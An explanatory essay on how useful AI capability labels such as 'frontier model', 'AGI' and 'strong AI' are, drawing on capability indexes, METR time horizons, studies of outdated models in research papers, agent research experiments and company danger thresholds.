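GPT-5's status as a frontier model depends on whether GPT-5 Pro had been "widely deployed" for a year. If it had, GPT-5 doesn't count, because an older model beats it. Otherwise, GPT-5 is compared only with weaker models and still counts.

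These results do little harm in a rule about membership, but they would do more harm in a law. A developer's duties could begin or end because of half a point, which would give it a strong reason to argue about which benchmarks Epoch should include.

### How far behind the research is

A model's distance from the frontier also affects how people should read research about AI. A doctor who reads that "AI" is bad at interpreting heart tests may not realise that the study used a model from two years ago. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure how common this is.

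They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a language model, then read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that had tested a named model and reported numerical results, in fields including medicine, law, education, coding and science.

Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap in ECI for 12,668 of these papers. The gap is the score of the best model publicly available when a paper's researchers ran their tests, minus the score of the best model they tested. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of the papers had tested the best model available. The median gap was 12.63 points in education and 3.09 in scientific reasoning.

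The gap grew by 4.07 points for each year of publication, while the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period. Researchers were therefore moving to better models, but not fast enough to keep up. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model used in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because most papers don't state when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor could check the full text of 4,757 papers for a testing date, and only 18.4% gave one. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. If it took place earlier, the best model available at the time was weaker and the true gap was smaller.

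| Assumption about the date of testing | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the date (746 papers) | 3.52 |

Papers that stated a date keep it in every row, so the first three rows differ only in what they assume about the rest.

The figure of 3.52 is the most reliable for the papers it covers because it doesn't require guessing the date. But those papers aren't typical. In medicine, 28% of papers gave a date, compared with 5% in coding, and researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully. At the frontier's average pace, 3.52 points is about three and a half months of progress and 10.45 points is about ten months. The safest conclusion is that the typical paper tests a model that is already between a few months and about a year behind the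 best.

Many papers nevertheless draw conclusions about AI in general rather than just the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do this, plus or minus about five percentage points. They used a language model to classify the abstracts and checked its judgements against 231 papers that they had both classified themselves. The two sometimes disagreed, and the estimate would have been 50.2% using one person's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The practice also seems to be getting more common.

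Readers often can't tell what was tested. Among papers about models that can reason before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts mentioned whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. That setting can affect scores as much as the choice of model, as Astra's results in the plain harness on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, which might fail in the same way, so the papers' conclusions could still be right. They also found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions had used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. Their study therefore doesn't support the suspicion that researchers make AI look bad by testing old models, but it does give readers a reason to check the model's name before relying on any result.

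The study has other weaknesses:

- The search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two large subject areas that they checked.
- When a paper said only "ChatGPT", they treated it as a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Guessing the model from the date of the paper instead reduces the median gap to 9.01 points.
- ECI measures general ability, so it may underrate a model built specially for law or medicine. This probably had little effect, because hardly any of the papers' main models were specialised.

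The measured difference between models can depend heavily on a single date and the choice of index. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers that had used a weaker model when the same company had a better one released within 90 days of it, and found a median difference of 12.63 points. Most of these cases paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which their data placed exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, and correcting the date removes those pairs and reduces the median to 8.54 points. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median difference was zero.

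Gringras and Salahshoor call ECI the "least-bad option" for their purpose, which seems fair. The median gap was positive and growing on ECI, the Artificial Analysis index and Chatbot Arena's ratings, so the claim that research lags behind the frontier doesn't depend on which of the three is used.

### What an agreed measure would have to fix

Existing measures are good enough for rough comparisons, but making one of them official would require several decisions that testing cannot settle.

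A measure of how close a model is to the frontier depends first on which abilities count and how much. AA-Briefcase should count heavily in a list of the best assistants for office work, but it hardly matters for a law about catastrophic risk. Such a law should give far more weight to a test of help with biological weapons, even if most customers would never notice how models differ on it. A measure built for one of these purposes may rank the models wrongly for the other.

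Testers also have to decide how to run each model. ECI takes a model's best result from different settings, which suits a regulator who worries about what a determined user could get out of the model. Running every model under the same conditions is fairer for comparing products. A cost limit could also change the comparison. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same score, but Artificial Analysis spent $3.26 per task on Astra and $7.63 on Fable. With a limit of $4 per task, Fable couldn't have used the setting that gave it that score.

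A measure also has to specify which models are used for comparison. Companies would have to reveal how good their unreleased models are for those to be included. If unreleased models are left out, the official frontier may be well behind the real one, which would make every company look closer to the frontier than it is.

A measure would also need a cut-off, which could be a number of points, a number of months or a place in the rankings. A limit of 12 ECI points below the leader would have excluded GPT-5 Pro on the day Astra came out, which seems right, but it would also have removed many models from the category at once without making any of them safer. Any cut-off would need a margin for error, so that a model doesn't gain or lose frontier status over half a point.

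Finally, the measure needs rules for how it can be revised. A fixed set of tests gives everyone certainty, but only until models score near the maximum. If the tests change, whoever maintains them has the power to decide which companies the regulations cover. Using training compute avoids most of these decisions, but compute doesn't measure ability. A law that used a capability index would have to name a particular version or accept future versions in advance, as Congress did with the list of medicines.

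## Whether the labels describe what current systems can do

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital a "frontier model", which some people call AGI, to summarise patients' notes. The hospital knows that the model is impressive, but not whether it will leave a drug allergy out of a summary. This complaint about the labels can be put as an argument:

1. A label for capability should let its user predict what a system can do.
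2. What current AI systems can do varies widely with the task, the reliability required and the setup.
3. The labels, as most people use them, specify none of these.
4. Therefore the labels predict little about what current systems can do.

Uneven ability alone wouldn't make a label useless. Anyone told that a woman runs marathons can predict that she will find ten kilometres easy and may be poor at lifting weights, because marathon runners are uneven in much the same way. Unevenness is a problem for a label only if the systems that share it differ from each other or have weak points that are hard to guess.

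### Same length of task, opposite results

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all succeed less than 2% of the time. The horizon is therefore a rough guide to how many tasks of that length GPT-5 could do, but users also need to know which ones.

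The choice of tasks also affects the horizon. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and testing software in January, it raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% but its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11%. These tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage hours of work in one field and seconds in another.

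Newer models also have uneven abilities. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. A company that replaced Sol with Astra because Astra was the newer flagship could have ended up with worse customer service.

### The cost of demanding 80%

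The hospital wouldn't accept summaries that were right half the time. METR therefore also reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calculates from the same curve:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, because a model with an 80% success rate succeeds four times for every failure. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

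Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the second case. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours in March 2026, according to METR (2026), and its 80% horizon was a little over one hour. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Weeks earlier, the best 80% horizon had been 1.5 hours, and the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Reliability is improving quickly, but the 80% horizon is still much shorter than the 50% horizon.

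The curve may exaggerate this gap. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve flatter. METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones. The 50% horizon was then about four times the 80% horizon instead of about ten times.

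The table shows how far the answer can move for Opus 4.6, or for the best public models of the same month.

| What the figure covers | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% success on all METR's tasks | About 12 hours |
| 50% success on METR's private tasks only | About 7 hours |
| 80% success on all METR's tasks | A little over 1 hour |
| 50% success on large software tasks that are easy to check | Between a month and several years |

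The last figure is an estimate from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" means software engineering. It assumes a good harness and a budget similar to what a person would cost.

METR's analysis also contains some evidence that a model's time horizon changes predictably with the reliability required. Of the curves METR tried, the one that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks had the same steepness for every model. If that is right, the 80% horizon is roughly the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so anyone who knows one can estimate the other, though the labels don't indicate either one.

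### Two rejected papers and months of programming

An AI agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so it can use tools and keep working for hours or days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data that a certain kind of model receives.

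The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, further money for computing, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed faults in rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers who wrote the original papers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit despite explicit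 instructions.

Before seeing any results, twelve of the project's collaborators predicted how the agents would do. They were right to doubt the papers' quality, giving a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators hadn't seen the research questions, but they worked on AI and knew exactly which model, tools and budget the agents would have. If they misjudged the engineering, a hospital manager who knows only that a model is "frontier" is unlikely to do better.

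Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Several core team members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this and have published the reviews. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. That agent used a more realistic dataset but again failed to make a new contribution, and it spent its entire model budget in just over two days. Neither experiment used Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the results don't show what the strongest models of autumn 2026 can do.

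Agents have done far better on other long projects. In March 2026, a researcher at Redwood Research described giving agents two software projects, each of which would take people between 3 and 30 years. After one or two hours of human guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was poor, and the researcher didn't reveal what the projects were, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Still, even 3 months is far longer than the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6.

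Redwood's explanation is that an agent can write tests for this kind of software and then keep fixing whatever fails them. A bad decision does little lasting harm because the next test exposes it. An agent has no comparable test for whether its research question has become boring. On an AI research task with a clear score but few easy improvements left, Redwood's agent made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas.

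Astra's FrontierMath score shows that this can't be the whole explanation. A program can check the answers to those problems, but the model doesn't see the result while it is working. However, developers can use problems of this kind in training, and Redwood expects models to do better on them than on tasks that are hard to check. How easily someone can check the work is a rough criterion, but it predicts these results better than any of the three labels.

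### A model or a system?

People apply the labels to models, but a model can't do this work alone. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that writers define "AI system" about twice as often as "AI model", and that the boundary between them remains unclear. For neural networks, they propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, a model cannot receive a question by itself, so every benchmark score strictly belongs to a system.

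Responsibility for harm can depend on the difference between a model and the system built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts they had added to the system drew out the obscene replies. Adding tools and memory can also draw out a model's useful or dangerous abilities.

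Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a harness can add to a score. A harness may also suit one model better than another. Kirgis and colleagues found in a pilot that GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use OpenClaw effectively, so a ranking based only on OpenClaw would have understated what that model could do with other harnesses.

One solution is to define a model's ability as the best it can do in any harness, but nobody can try every harness. Under that definition, a model could become AGI months after its release because someone wrote better software around it. A hospital needs to know what the product it is buying can do, and that product may have fewer tools and a smaller budget than the system that earned the headline score.

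Better harnesses won't fix everything, though. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness after the pilots, and it made sweeping changes based on single results without solving the main problems. Redwood similarly thinks the gap between METR's tasks and easily checked software work comes mostly from the tasks, not the harness.

### Does a label have to predict anything?

The argument depends on the assumption that a capability label should let people predict what a system can do, but a relative label doesn't have to. "Frontier model", in the sense based on rank, is a relative label, much as "in the lead" describes a runner's position but not her speed. It is therefore unfair to criticize the term for giving no information about drug allergies.

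Relative claims can also hold when tests produce very different absolute rates. OpenAI put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2% and Sol's at 12.2%, while Artificial Analysis put them at 51% and 92% on a different test. A hospital can't tell from these figures how often Astra will invent something in a patient's notes, but both tests support the claim that Astra hallucinates less often than Sol.

This defence covers only the definition's literal meaning. Legislators put duties on frontier models because they predict that models near the top will be able to do dangerous things. That prediction may be a good one, but it is about ability, so it needs evidence beyond the model's rank.

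Another reply is that people's abilities are uneven too, yet employers find labels such as "qualified accountant" useful. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, explain why the comparison is misleading. Employers look for the skills that distinguish one candidate from another because they can usually assume that all candidates have basic abilities in perception, reasoning and communication. They don't need to check that an accountant can keep to a nine-page limit, but it is worth checking this for an AI agent, even one that can repair a cluster of computers.

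A stronger reply is that a general score predicts a good deal. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, accounts for most of the variation in models' results on widely used benchmarks, though it is much less helpful for choosing between two recent models. This predictive power is a good reason to publish the score, but a poor defence of the label, because a label keeps very little of the information in a score. GPT-5 Pro and Astra both counted as frontier models under the 12-month rule on the day Astra came out, although they were about 16 points apart.

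### What is left of each label

The argument doesn't affect "strong AI" in Searle's sense, which was never a claim about performance. In its later sense, "strong AI" is no more or less useful than "AGI" for predicting what a system can do.

How much users can predict from the label "AGI" depends on the definition. If a system met METR's strict version, with its months-long projects, users could predict a great deal, because that definition rules out large gaps in office work. The rejected papers are evidence that the systems Kirgis and colleagues tested would not have met it. Current systems clearly meet looser definitions, such as beating educated adults at many tasks, but users can predict less from these because a system can meet them and still fail at the task a user cares about.

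Under a strict definition of AGI, "not AGI" is a nearly useless description of what a system can do. It applies to a pocket calculator, and it may also apply to an agent that can do months of programming.

The definition of "frontier model" based on rank is still useful for deciding which models to test first. A compute threshold still works as a legal trigger, because it measures only the size of a training run. The argument weakens the definition based on danger more, because that definition implies an ability without specifying which one. A company told only that a model "could cause severe harm" doesn't know whether to protect its network or its laboratory.

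### Profiles of abilities

Prunty and colleagues propose describing a system by its level in each of several abilities. They used two language models to rate 19,535 benchmark questions, on a scale from 0 to 5, by how much of each ability a question demands. They compare these ratings with the questions a system gets right to estimate the level at which it starts to fail. They argue that a weaker system that fails only at identifiable kinds of task can be safer to use than a stronger one that fails at random, because people know when to check the weaker system's work.

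For each ability that a question requires, the method calculates a margin, which is the system's level minus the level demanded. It then combines the margins so that the weakest counts most:

combined margin = −ln(average of e^(−margin))

Suppose a question needs factual knowledge and planning, and a system has margins of +3 for knowledge and −1 for planning. The ordinary average is +1, which gives a 73% chance of success if the model's other constant is zero. The formula above gives about −0.3 and a 42% chance, because strong knowledge only partly makes up for poor planning.

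Prunty and colleagues tested six systems from Google and OpenAI and found that estimated levels varied more between abilities than between systems. All six were strong in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. Their average estimated level was 5.6 for factual knowledge and 0.3 for keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest level in planning, at 4.3, followed by the next best system at 2.4.

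This makes the labels somewhat more informative. If systems of one generation have similar strengths and weaknesses, someone who has used several of them can make a fair guess about the next. But that guess comes from experience with those systems, not from the definition of "frontier model", and Gemini's lead in planning shows that it could soon be out of date. Most of the six systems were also small or old by the summer of 2026, so the profile may not fit Astra at all.

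To match systems to jobs, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. A hospital could use this approach to see that summarising notes relies more on language and scheduling operations more on planning, then try different systems for each. This allows a comparison but doesn't give a probability of success, because the employees rated how important each ability was rather than how much of it a task needs.

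The profile also depends on many choices. The two models' ratings differed so much on which questions required attention and self-control that Prunty and colleagues dropped that ability, though a hospital might consider it vital. They merged the 16 abilities they kept into eight groups because the same questions tended to require several at once. They tested the method on simulated systems that met its assumptions, so the test doesn't show that real systems meet them. Hardly any questions required a high level of any ability, so the method is less informative about the best models.

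### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies also classify models by whether they have reached a dangerous level of ability in one field. This applies the advice to watch for named dangers instead of AGI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, for instance, it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

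In September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. A bank can learn much more from this than from "frontier model", including which kind of attack to prepare for and that an attacker might need little skill. The mention of tools also helps with the model-or-system problem. But the level describes what Astra can do without restrictions, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, so the bank's own staff may find that version much less useful for testing their defences than "Critical" suggests.

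Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. The distinction matters for defence, because a health service can stock treatments for a known disease but not for one that nobody has seen. Neither threshold measures whether a model is good at chemistry homework or at summarising patients' notes.

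Deciding whether a model has crossed one of these lines still takes judgement. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution, so the level can reflect abilities a company can't rule out as well as those it has measured. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of offensive cyber skills, is strong evidence of ability, but it can't show how far that ability extends beyond the test. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. The two statements are compatible, since a model may speed up experts without enabling them to make a new kind of weapon. Both companies decide for themselves how much help from their own models is too much.
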